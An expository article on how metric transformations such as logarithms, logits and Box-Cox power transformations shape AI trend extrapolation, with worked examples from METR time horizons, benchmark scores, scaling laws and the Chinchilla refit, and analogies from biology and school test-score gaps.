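# Metric transformations and empirical assumptions in AI trend extrapolation

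## What a fitted trend is and what transforming a metric does

Trend extrapolation is a method of forecasting that fits a curve to past measurements and extends it beyond the last one to predict a date or a level. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to the computation used to train AI systems, the systems' scores on standard tests (benchmarks), and the length of the tasks the systems can complete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, reports that models built on trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation put their central estimates for artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. The review says that these compute trends, and the regular relations between computation and performance known as scaling laws, carry real predictive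 signal. It also says that the field has no collection of past forecasts with known outcomes to check its methods against.

Before fitting a trend, forecasters often apply a metric transformation, which means they replace the quantity they measured with a function of it, most commonly its logarithm. The transformation can be as harmless as converting miles to kilometres, or it can determine the forecast, and it is often hard to tell which from the finished chart.

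### The working parts of a trend fit

METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produced a fit whose parts are easy to identify. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they estimated a time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The estimate was 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, a model from early 2025.

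On the horizontal axis they put the date on which the developer first announced each model. On the vertical axis they put the logarithm of the time horizon. The functional form, meaning the family of curves from which the fit has to come, was a straight line:

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

Here α sets the height of the line and β its slope. Kwa and colleagues chose both by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. This method makes an assumption about scatter, because on a logarithmic axis it counts a miss by a factor of two the same for a horizon of seconds as for one of hours. The fitted slope corresponds to one doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

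Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line to a time horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours is an increase by a factor of about 91, or roughly six and a half doublings, which would take about 3.7 years at 207 days each. Counting from o3 gives a somewhat earlier date than counting from the line, because o3 sits above the line. The data do not cover those 3.7 years. Kwa and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and warn that the trend may change and that their tasks may not represent real software work.

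Each of these parts could have been different. If the horizontal axis shows compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model, the vertical axis usually shows a benchmark score or loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Such a fit contains no dates, so to get one, the forecaster must also predict how much compute developers will use and when.

The type of curve fitted to the data matters at least as much as the axes. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with two sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise steeply and then flatten. One covers the base models and the other covers the later gains from reasoning. Beyond the last data points, METR's curve climbs ever faster, while the sigmoid model levels off in the near future, partly because it is built to plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of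 reasoning.

Fitting a trend also requires choosing which points to use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from METR's time horizons for 32 models at an 80% chance of success and keeps the ten models whose names contain "gpt". It converts release dates to day numbers counted from zero, divides every horizon by that of GPT-4, takes logarithms, fits a least-squares line and projects it to the end of 2030. Renumbering the dates and dividing by GPT-4's horizon could not have altered the growth rate. Taking logarithms is the transformation that makes the straight line represent exponential growth.

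### Logarithms, logits and what they preserve

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you must double 1 to reach it. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Base 10 counts tenfold increases instead, so the base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2. Scientists also use the natural logarithm, written ln, whose base is about 2.718. *The logarithm transformation*, a set of Duke University teaching notes on forecasting, explains that logarithms to different bases differ only by a constant multiplier. Changing the base therefore changes the numbers on the axis but not the doubling time.

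Logarithms are useful for trends because they turn multiplication into addition. If a quantity grows by the same factor each year, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so the logarithm plots as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. METR's 207-day doubling time, for instance, is a slope of about 1.8 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

The logit is a related transformation for scores that must stay within a fixed range. For a success rate p between 0 and 1, the logit is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. On this scale, the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%, although it is less than a quarter as large in percentage points. Hyndman's *Forecasting within limits* gives the general version for any lower limit a and upper limit b, log((x−a)/(b−x)),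 and applies it to egg prices constrained to between 50 and 400 cents. The forecaster extends the trend on the unbounded scale and converts it back, which keeps the forecast within the limits and rules out a benchmark score of 110%.

SAS's software manual *Transforming Time Series* gives the usual practical reasons for transforming a series. Many forecasting methods work best on data with an unrestricted range, a linear trend and constant scatter, and a transformation can often bring a series closer to that. A forecaster can accept these reasons without holding any view about what the transformed numbers mean.

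The logarithm and the logit are monotone transformations, which keep the order of values but may stretch or shrink the gaps between them. An affine transformation, x′ = ax + b with a positive, changes only the unit and the zero point, so it also keeps the relative sizes of the gaps. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5, add 32) is affine, and so is counting release dates in days from a chosen start. Dividing every time horizon by GPT-4's is also affine, and on a logarithmic scale it shifts the whole line down by a fixed distance.

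### One series on two axes

Suppose a series starts at 1 and doubles every year. Someone plots it on a linear axis with one centimetre per unit, then again on a logarithmic axis with one centimetre per doubling.

| Year | Value | Height on the plain axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 | 2 | 2 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 4 cm | 2 cm |
| 3 | 8 | 8 cm | 3 cm |
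| 4 (forecast) | 16 | 16 cm | 4 cm |

The points curve upwards on the plain axis, each rise twice the one before, and lie on a straight line on the logarithmic axis. Both plots show the same function, though the first can suggest an explosion and the second steady, even dull, progress. The curve is value = 2^year, the line is log₂(value) = year, and taking logarithms or undoing them converts one equation into the other. Extending the line by a year gives a height of 4, which converts back to 2⁴ = 16, the same value that extending the curve gives directly.

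So an argument over whether this series is "really" exponential or "really" linear would have no content. It is exponential in the value and linear in the logarithm of the value, and both descriptions give the same forecast for every future year. (Someone who fitted a straight line to the plain values 1, 2, 4 and 8 would get a different next value, but only by choosing a different function.)

### What the numbers mean before anyone transforms them

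"Twice as much" made sense for the invented series, but it doesn't make sense for all numbers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of measurement scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), during a long dispute over whether anyone can measure sensations such as loudness. He sorted scales by the transformations they can undergo without losing information. Three of his types matter for trends.

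| Scale | What has meaning | Transformations that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 |
| Interval | Order and the size of gaps | x′ = ax + b | Temperature in degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and multiples | x′ = ax | Temperature in kelvins |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of one object at 60 °C and another at 30 °C, where it would be a mistake to call the warmer one twice as hot. In Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. In kelvins, which count from absolute zero, they are about 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.1. Comparisons of differences hold on all three scales, so the step from 30 °C to 60 °C equals the step from 60 °C to 90 °C on each. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement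 and Measurement Theory* makes the general point that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on which scale the observer chose.

Stevens also held that logarithms are properly used only with ratio scales, and the doubling series shows why. If the temperatures on four successive days are 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees Celsius, the values double daily and form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, which do not double and form a curve on a logarithmic axis. The apparent exponential trend depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. An AI capability index with an arbitrary zero can have the same problem, but a count of arithmetic operations does not, because its zero means that no operations were performed.

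Even on an interval scale, whether two gaps are equal may depend on convention, as the physicist Ernst Mach argued about temperature in 1896. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a fluid, and because different fluids expand at rates that are not in a fixed proportion to one another, equal steps on one thermometer are unequal on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly with temperature until people settle on a standard fluid, because "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning before that. Realists about measurement reply that if nothing existed apart from the procedures, it would be hard to understand what scientists mean by measurement error, or why newer instruments improve on older ones and separate methods so often agree.

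The example is useful even if neither side is entirely right. Stevens ended by endorsing a description of measurement as assigning numerals to things "so as to represent facts and conventions" about them, which leaves open how much of any scale is fact and how much is convention.

### Way of drawing or claim about the world

Redrawing a given curve on another axis, as with the doubling series, changes only how the curve looks. An AI forecaster makes a claim about the world when they pick the scale on which to expect a straight line and extend that line past the data, or when they treat equal distances on the axis as equal amounts of progress.

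METR's plot involves both kinds of claim, and they need different evidence. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method did not guarantee the exponential growth in the plot, which is an empirical finding. That finding is evidence about growth in human minutes. The straight line does not show whether going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large an advance in ability as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

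Four kinds of scale are common in this field. Log compute is the logarithm of a count of operations, which is a ratio scale, so every tenfold increase covers the same distance on the axis. Converted scores are benchmark results or error rates passed through a function such as the logit, which spreads out values crowded near 0% or 100%. Latent indices come from a statistical model that infers one number per system from many benchmark scores, in units the modeller has to choose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, estimates growth at the frontier at about 0.55 such units a year. Human task time, the scale behind METR's horizons, expresses an AI system's ability as the minutes or hours people need for the same work, though Nguyen and Fithian stress that the plotted value is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity.

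## When a transformation changes the forecast and when it only relabels the axis

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 20% in year one, 40% in year two and 60% in year three. A straight line through the three scores gives 80% for year four. Converting the scores to logits, fitting a line by least squares and converting the result back gives 79%. The same procedure with logarithms gives 109%, which is above the maximum score.

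| Score in % | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 20 | 40 | 60 | | |
| Line in raw scores | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Line in logits | 20 | 39 | 61 | 79 | 90 |
| Line in logarithms | 21 | 36 | 63 | 109 | 189 |

These lines are different hypotheses about the world. The raw line adds 20 percentage points a year, the logit line multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4 a year, and the log line multiplies the score by about 1.7 a year. The forecaster can reject the log line because it predicts scores above 100%, but the three scores give little reason to choose between the other two. The logit line misses the observed scores by less than 1.5 points, and chance alone would typically move a score of 40% on a 500-question test by about two points.

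The two surviving forecasts differ by one point in year four and ten points in year five. They differ even more on when the benchmark will be nearly solved. The raw line reaches 99% just before year five, and the logit line reaches it after year 7.5.

Relabelling the axis does not change the forecast, just as it left the forecast for the doubling series at 16. On a logit axis, the raw line's scores of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% sit at heights of −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. They no longer lie on a straight line, but the last height still converts back to 80%. The same holds for any curve and any increasing transformation. The forecast changes only if the forecaster replaces the converted curve with a new straight line on the new axis.

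### Errors have to move with the curve

A complete forecast includes the scatter around the curve, and scatter that is equal on the raw axis becomes unequal and slightly lopsided on a logarithmic one. For example, if scores typically fall within 5 percentage points of the raw line, the band at 20% runs from 15% to 25%, which in natural logarithms is from 0.29 below the line to 0.22 above it. At 80%, the band runs from 75% to 85%, which is only about 0.06 either way.

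A forecaster who transfers the curve and its error band to a logarithmic axis, where the band is uneven, gets the same probability for every event as before, because a score exceeds 90% exactly when its logarithm exceeds the logarithm of 90%. Assuming a straight line with equal scatter on that axis is a new hypothesis about both the curve and the errors.

Errors can be additive, y = f(x) + ε, or multiplicative, y = f(x)·e^ε. A stopwatch that is off by up to a second produces additive errors, while people who take anywhere from half to twice the typical time on a task produce multiplicative ones. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative equation makes the error additive, ln y = ln f(x) + ε, so a least-squares fit to logarithms suits multiplicative errors.

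For METR's time horizons, the choice of scale matters a great deal. A least-squares fit to unlogged minutes would depend almost entirely on the last few models, because being off by a factor of ten on a two-second horizon adds almost nothing to the squared error.

All of this concerns the vertical axis. The statisticians Box and Cox (1964) point out in *An Analysis of Transformations* that transforming only the horizontal variable does not change the errors. Putting compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis can straighten a curve, but it adds no assumption about how benchmark scores scatter.

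### Comparing fits across scales

The usual measures of fit can't show whether a line fits better on one scale than on another. Suppose a fitted line gives 40% and the actual score is 42%. The miss is 2 if the forecaster writes scores as percentages and 0.02 if they write them as fractions, but in natural logarithms it is about 0.05 either way. So the logarithmic fit looks far better than the raw fit in percentages and worse than the raw fit in fractions. OnlineStatBook's *Box-Cox Transformations* warns in general that the variance of the residuals, the misses left after fitting, is not comparable across transformations. R², the share of variance that a fit accounts for, has the same problem, because the variance is of a different quantity on each scale.

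The remedy starts from the likelihood, which is the probability density that a model assigns to the data people actually observed. A density is a probability per unit, and changing the scale changes the unit. For a transformation g, the two densities are related by

density of y = density of g(y) × g′(y)

For the natural logarithm, g′(y) is 1/y, so the forecaster multiplies the likelihood from the logarithmic fit by 1/y for each observation. The product of these factors is the Jacobian of the transformation. Without this correction, the comparison favours whichever scale compresses the numbers most.

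Box and Cox used the Jacobian to estimate a transformation from the data themselves. They worked with a family of transformations for positive values, indexed by a number λ:

y^(λ) = (y^λ − 1)/λ if λ is not 0, and ln y if λ is 0

With λ = 1 the data keep their original shape, λ = ½ amounts to a square root, and λ = −1 to a reciprocal. For each λ on a grid, the statistician transforms the data, fits the linear model and records the residual variance σ̂²(λ). With n observations, the score for that λ is

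L(λ) = −(n/2) ln σ̂²(λ) + (λ − 1) Σ ln yᵢ

The first term measures the fit on the transformed scale, and the second is the logarithm of the Jacobian. The best λ has the highest score, and the values of λ scoring within about 1.9 of that peak form an approximate 95% confidence interval. Equivalently, one can divide the transformed values by the geometric mean of the data raised to the power λ − 1, which makes the residual sums of squares directly comparable. In the example of 42% against 40%, this rescaling turns the logarithmic miss of 0.05 into about 2 for percentages and 0.02 for fractions, close to the raw miss in both cases.

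Box and Cox tried the method on two experiments. The first measured the survival times of 48 animals, each given one of three poisons and one of four treatments. The best λ was about −0.75, with an interval from −1.13 to −0.37. That interval includes the reciprocal, which can naturally be read as the rate of dying, and using it made the experiment almost three times as sensitive. The second counted how many loading cycles each of 27 specimens of worsted yarn survived. The best λ was −0.06, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.06, so the data strongly supported a logarithm and ruled out the raw counts. The original experimenters had fitted a complicated second-degree equation to those counts, and nearly all the complication disappeared on the logarithmic scale.

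Much of the yarn result's precision came from assuming a simple linear model. The method is meant to find a scale on which the model is simple, the scatter is constant and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. When Box and Cox dropped the requirement for a simple linear model and kept the other two, the interval widened to between −0.48 and 0.13. A forecaster who picks the scale on which past data look straightest relies even more on simplicity, and also needs it to continue beyond the data. Box and Cox recommended using the method as a guide, alongside physical laws and known behaviour at extremes. A benchmark's 100% ceiling is one such known extreme, though the logit, which keeps forecasts below that ceiling, is not in their family of power transformations.

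Statisticians later argued over how much to trust results on a scale chosen from the data. Bickel and Doksum suggested in 1981 that the subsequent analysis may need to be modified considerably to account for that choice, a view that *The analysis of transformed data* opposes. Box and Cox replied in *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited, Rebutted* that the apparent difficulties came partly from neglecting the Jacobian and partly from stating conclusions as a number on an arbitrary scale. A slope is such a number, and *Box–Cox Transformations in Linear Models* (2002) plots the estimated slope for one data set on a logarithmic axis because it varies so much over the plausible values of λ.

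Converting a forecast back to percentages or hours answers this objection, since those units do not depend on λ. The forecast is still subject to uncertainty about λ, because each plausible value gives a different extrapolation.

### The dispute over power laws in biology

Biologists have long argued about this choice. Many biological quantities follow a power law, y = a·x^b, where x might be an animal's body mass and y its metabolic rate. The traditional method takes logarithms of both sides, which gives the straight line ln y = ln a + b·ln x, and fits it by least squares. Critics, including the biologist Gary Packard, said researchers should fit the curve directly to the original measurements. If they were right, decades of published exponents would have been in doubt.

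Xiao, White and colleagues (2011), in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, compared logarithmic and direct fits on simulated data with known exponents, using realistic settings from published data sets. The logarithmic fit estimated the exponent better in 427 of 471 cases with multiplicative errors, and the direct fit did better in 238 of 239 cases with additive errors. With the wrong method, nominal 95% intervals could contain the true value as rarely as 20% of the time.

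Xiao and colleagues then compared likelihoods, with the 1/y factor included, to see which kind of error real data have. Of the 471 published data sets, 68.6% fitted multiplicative errors better, 16.6% fitted additive errors better, and the rest were unclear. Their main example was the metabolic rate of mammals, for which theory predicts an exponent of 0.75. The logarithmic fit gives 0.74 and the direct fit gives 0.91, with intervals that do not overlap. For an animal a thousand times heavier, an exponent of 0.74 implies a metabolic rate about 170 times higher, while 0.91 implies one about 540 times higher. They favored 0.74 because the evidence for multiplicative errors in this data set was overwhelming.

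Packard (2014), in *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression*, objected that an earlier comparison had included only two models, and that the better of two models may still be bad. The two models also differed in both the shape and the spread of their error distributions. The logarithmic model has lognormal errors whose spread grows with the size of the measurement, and the direct model has normal errors of constant spread, so the logarithmic model may fit better only because the spread grows.

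He re-analysed four of the data sets in detail, using up to nine models for each. In one, the logarithmic fit was better than all the others by a wide margin, but on the original scale 27 of the 29 points were in a narrow column at one end and two were at the other, with no pattern between them to describe. In another, the best model was a power law with an added constant and normally distributed errors of increasing spread. Its exponent was 0.80, compared with 0.72 from the logarithmic fit.

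Packard's examples show that a good logarithmic fit can hide poor data or a missing constant. They don't show how common this is, because he chose the four cases to illustrate problems and gave no tally for the 82 data sets he examined. He also accepted the logarithmic method where the residuals are lognormal. His remedy of always checking the fit on the original scale is sensible, though a plot on that scale makes errors among the small values almost invisible. Neither side's evidence supports choosing a scale out of habit.

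### Medians, means and the way back from logarithms

A forecast of a logarithm has to be converted back to the original units, and converting the average logarithm does not give the average of the original quantity. Suppose a forecaster thinks a time horizon next year is equally likely to be 50 hours or 200 hours. The average of the two logarithms is the logarithm of 100, but the average of the two horizons is 125 hours.

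Exponentiating the mean forecast of ln y gives the median of y if the forecast distribution is symmetric on the logarithmic scale. The mean and median of ln y are then equal, and an increasing transformation keeps half of the probability on each side of the median. When ln y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the median of y is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). If the median is 100 hours, the mean is about 127 hours with a standard deviation of a factor of two, and about 261 hours with a factor of four. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a horizon read off that line is a median in this sense.

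Whether to report the median or the mean depends on the use. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* notes that the median minimizes average absolute error and the mean minimizes average squared error. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) adds that means, unlike medians, can be summed. Someone forecasting the total compute of five companies from five separate logarithmic trends therefore needs the means, because adding the converted medians would usually give too low a central figure. The median is the right choice for estimating the year in which a trend is as likely as not to have passed a threshold.

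Prediction intervals are easier to convert back, because transforming their endpoints preserves the stated coverage. But they can still depend heavily on the scale on which the forecaster fitted the model. The textbook chapter *Transformations and adjustments* notes that transformations sometimes have little effect on the forecasts but a large effect on the intervals. In the benchmark example, the transformation makes little difference to the point forecasts for year four, but they differ clearly by year five.

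### Why acceleration depends on the scale

Let f(t) be a rising curve on the original scale and g an increasing transformation, so that the redrawn curve is g(f(t)). The chain rule gives its slope:

(g∘f)′ = g′(f)·f′

Since g′ is positive, the redrawn curve rises wherever the original rises. Differentiating once more, with the product rule, gives its acceleration:

(g∘f)″ = g″(f)·f′² + g′(f)·f″

The second term is the original acceleration multiplied by a positive number, so it has the same sign as that acceleration. The first term is the second derivative of the scale multiplied by the square of the original speed. If the scale bends downwards, as a logarithm does, this term is negative and can outweigh the second. For the natural logarithm, the redrawn curve accelerates only if f·f″ is greater than f′², meaning the original must grow faster than exponentially.

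A transformation can turn acceleration into deceleration. The series 1, 4, 9, 16 accelerates in raw units, with yearly gains of 3, 5 and 7, but slows down when measured in doublings, with gains of 2, 1.2 and 0.8. The logit transformation can make a steady trend appear to slow down and then speed up. A metric that rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% gains 20 percentage points each year, but its yearly gains in logits are 0.98, 0.81 and 0.98, because the logit function is concave below 50% and convex above it.

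Any steadily rising curve f becomes a straight line when its values are transformed by the inverse of f, and a further transformation can bend that line upward or downward. "Progress is accelerating" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the scale and explains why equal steps on it should count as equal progress.

A smooth transformation g can remove a gradual bend in a trend f, but not a sudden break. If the slope of f doubles on a particular day, the slope of the transformed curve also doubles that day, because g′ is the same just before and just after. With only a few noisy data points a year, though, it is hard to tell a break from a bend, which matters when interpreting the acceleration in AI capabilities that researchers have reported for 2024.

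Relabeling the axis does not change the date when a given curve crosses a threshold. If g is increasing, f(t) reaches a level c at the same moment that g(f(t)) reaches g(c). But fitting a new straight line after the transformation produces a different curve, which can move the date by years, as it did for the score of 99%.

| Statement about a given curve or forecast | After any increasing transformation | After a change of unit and zero point |
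|---|---|---|
| System A scores higher than system B | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The curve crosses a given level in a given year | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The median forecast is a given level | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The mean forecast is a given level | Can change | Unchanged |
| This year's gain is larger than last year's | Can reverse | Unchanged |
| Progress is accelerating | Can reverse | Unchanged |
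| One score is twice another | Can change | Changes if the zero moves |

### Test-score gaps in American schools

Published findings can depend on the choice of scale. Earlier research had found that the reading gap between Black and white American children is modest when they enter kindergarten and widens sharply in the first years of school. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked whether the gap would still widen on other scales. They argued that test scores are ordinal, so any transformation that keeps the order of the pupils is in principle as valid as the published scale.

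In their example, a test has four levels, a, b, c and d. Two Black pupils score a and c, and two white pupils score b and c. A year later, everyone has moved up one level. If the levels are equally spaced, the gap in average scores has not changed. If the step from b to c is negligible, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If that step is the only one that matters, the gap grows from zero to 1.15.

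Bond and Lang then used two large sets of real scores, from the reading part of the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT) and the reading test of the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K). They searched order-preserving scales for the one with the most growth in the gap, the one with the least, and the one on which early scores best predict later ones. The table gives the change in the gap between kindergarten and third grade, in standard deviations.

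| Scale | PIAT | ECLS-K |
|---|---|---|
| Published | +0.36 | +0.35 |
| Least growth | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Most growth | +0.58 | +0.64 |
| Best prediction of later scores | −0.05 | +0.26 |

On the PIAT, the same answers from the same children can produce a gap that more than doubles or one that nearly vanishes, depending on the scale. The most extreme scales are hard to believe because they are close to step functions, which treat most differences in score as zero. The scale that predicts best is a fairer challenge, and it also removes the growth on the PIAT. That result is still uncertain, because about 18% of the third graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, in a range where there are no kindergarten data to inform the spacing. On the ECLS-K, most of the growth remains under the predictive scale, but all of it occurs after first grade.

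Some findings held on every scale. When Bond and Lang adjusted the ECLS-K scores for a few socioeconomic characteristics of the children and their families, the kindergarten gap disappeared and reversed slightly, by 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations.

Bond and Lang found the bounds from the order of scores alone too wide to be useful, so they looked for a scale with a meaning outside the test. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, they replaced each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score in that grade eventually completed. The gap on this scale still grew rapidly in the early years, particularly in reading, but after they corrected for measurement error in the tests, it was large and roughly constant across the grades. This result depends on treating every additional year of education as an equal step. Readers may reasonably dispute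 that assumption, but they can argue about it without reference to the test.

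## Compute on a logarithmic axis

OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, according to Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). On a linear axis with GPT-4 ten centimetres from zero, GPT-3 would be 1.5 millimetres from zero and GPT-2 only 0.02 millimetres. On a logarithmic axis, the models are almost evenly spaced, with 1.9 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and 1.8 between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

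Plotting compute on a logarithmic axis makes the data easier to read. It also shows constant multiplication as a straight line, which suits training compute because developers have increased it by a roughly similar factor each year, about four. For forecasting, though, the main reason to use logarithms is that the usual equations for model performance raise compute to a power, and a logarithm turns that exponent into a slope.

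### The power law and its floor

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because the next word is often genuinely open. The standard scaling law therefore includes a floor:

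L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs. The difference L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α log C

which is a straight line in log C with slope −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which gives the same derivation, warns that the slope can differ between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical model and not a theorem. Why loss should follow a power law at all remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

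The logarithm of the total loss L is not linear in ln C, because L includes the constant floor E. The slope is −α(L − E)/L, which shrinks towards zero as L approaches E.

Suppose the floor is 1.7 and three models have reducible losses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, so their total losses are 2.70, 2.20 and 1.95. With α = 0.154, each halving of the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The natural logarithm of the reducible loss falls by 0.69 both times, while that of the total loss falls by 0.20 and then by 0.12.

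A researcher has to estimate the floor. If they guess 1.5, the logarithm of their estimate of the reducible loss falls by 0.54 and then by 0.44. These points lie nearly on a straight line, and a least-squares line through them misses the three measured losses by at most 0.023. The table extends that line, and a line fitted with no floor, to two larger models.

| Compute, relative to the first model | 1 | 90 | 8,100 | 730,000 | 66 million |
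|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss (floor 1.7) | 2.70 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.83 | 1.76 |
| Line with a floor of 1.5 | 2.68 | 2.22 | 1.94 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| Line with no floor | 2.66 | 2.26 | 1.92 | 1.63 | 1.39 |

In the last column, the line with a floor of 1.5 predicts a loss of 1.67, which no amount of compute could produce. The wrong floor also lowers the fitted exponent from 0.154 to 0.109. Too low a floor leaves more loss to remove, and too small an exponent removes it more slowly, so the two errors nearly cancel within the range of the data but not outside it.

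### How researchers have fitted the law

The first well-known power law relating loss to compute had no floor above zero. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and related loss L to compute C with the fit L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C₀ is a constant. They reported that the relation held across eight orders of magnitude in compute. They saw no sign of flattening at the upper end, but noted that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

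Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and added a floor, with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. Loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either would reduce it equally, which means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two terms then stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and both fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This combined exponent takes the place of α in the simpler law. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget.

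Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, later found that the published equation did not fit the data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula again.

| | Original fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
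| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Combined exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

One cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors where they should have summed them, so the search for the best parameters stopped too early. Rounding also contributed, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit has a higher floor and a larger exponent, the same trade-off as in the invented example.

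If halving the reducible loss takes k times as much compute, then A·(kC)^(−α) = ½·A·C^(−α), so k = 2^(1/α). For α = 0.154, k is about 90, the figure that Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) give for the original Chinchilla law in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. The result is very sensitive to α. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models with a different tokeniser and different data, which makes k about 1,700. The 90-fold figure therefore describes one fit to one set of training runs and should not be treated as a constant of the field.

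Fitting practice remains uneven. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how they had fitted the curve. Among the papers that reported the number of data points, most used fewer than 50. The survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate.

They also found that many researchers take logarithms and fit a straight line, which they say is "generally not advised" because it changes the distribution of the errors and exaggerates errors at small values. That objection applies only if the errors are additive on the original scale. A straight-line fit also omits the loss floor, E, which is harder to defend. Hoffmann and colleagues kept E in the formula and compared the logarithm of the full predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured loss.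 This treats errors as multiplicative without assuming that log L follows a straight line.

Even a careful fit of the right formula can leave the forecast uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for parameter values that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 on one data set and 146 on another. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, because the standard procedure's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

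Changing the formula can also matter, especially when the data are sparse. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that adds an interaction between model size and the amount of training data. On one full data set, the formulas have R² values of 0.995 and 0.998, and their errors far outside the fitted range are almost the same, at 2.46 and 2.32. On an L-shaped selection of runs from the same source, the errors are 9.82 and 1.57.

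### Straight lines on log-x charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced the reasoning model o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Both charts have compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis with no numbers. Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with the compute used in training in one chart, and with the compute used to answer the questions in the other.

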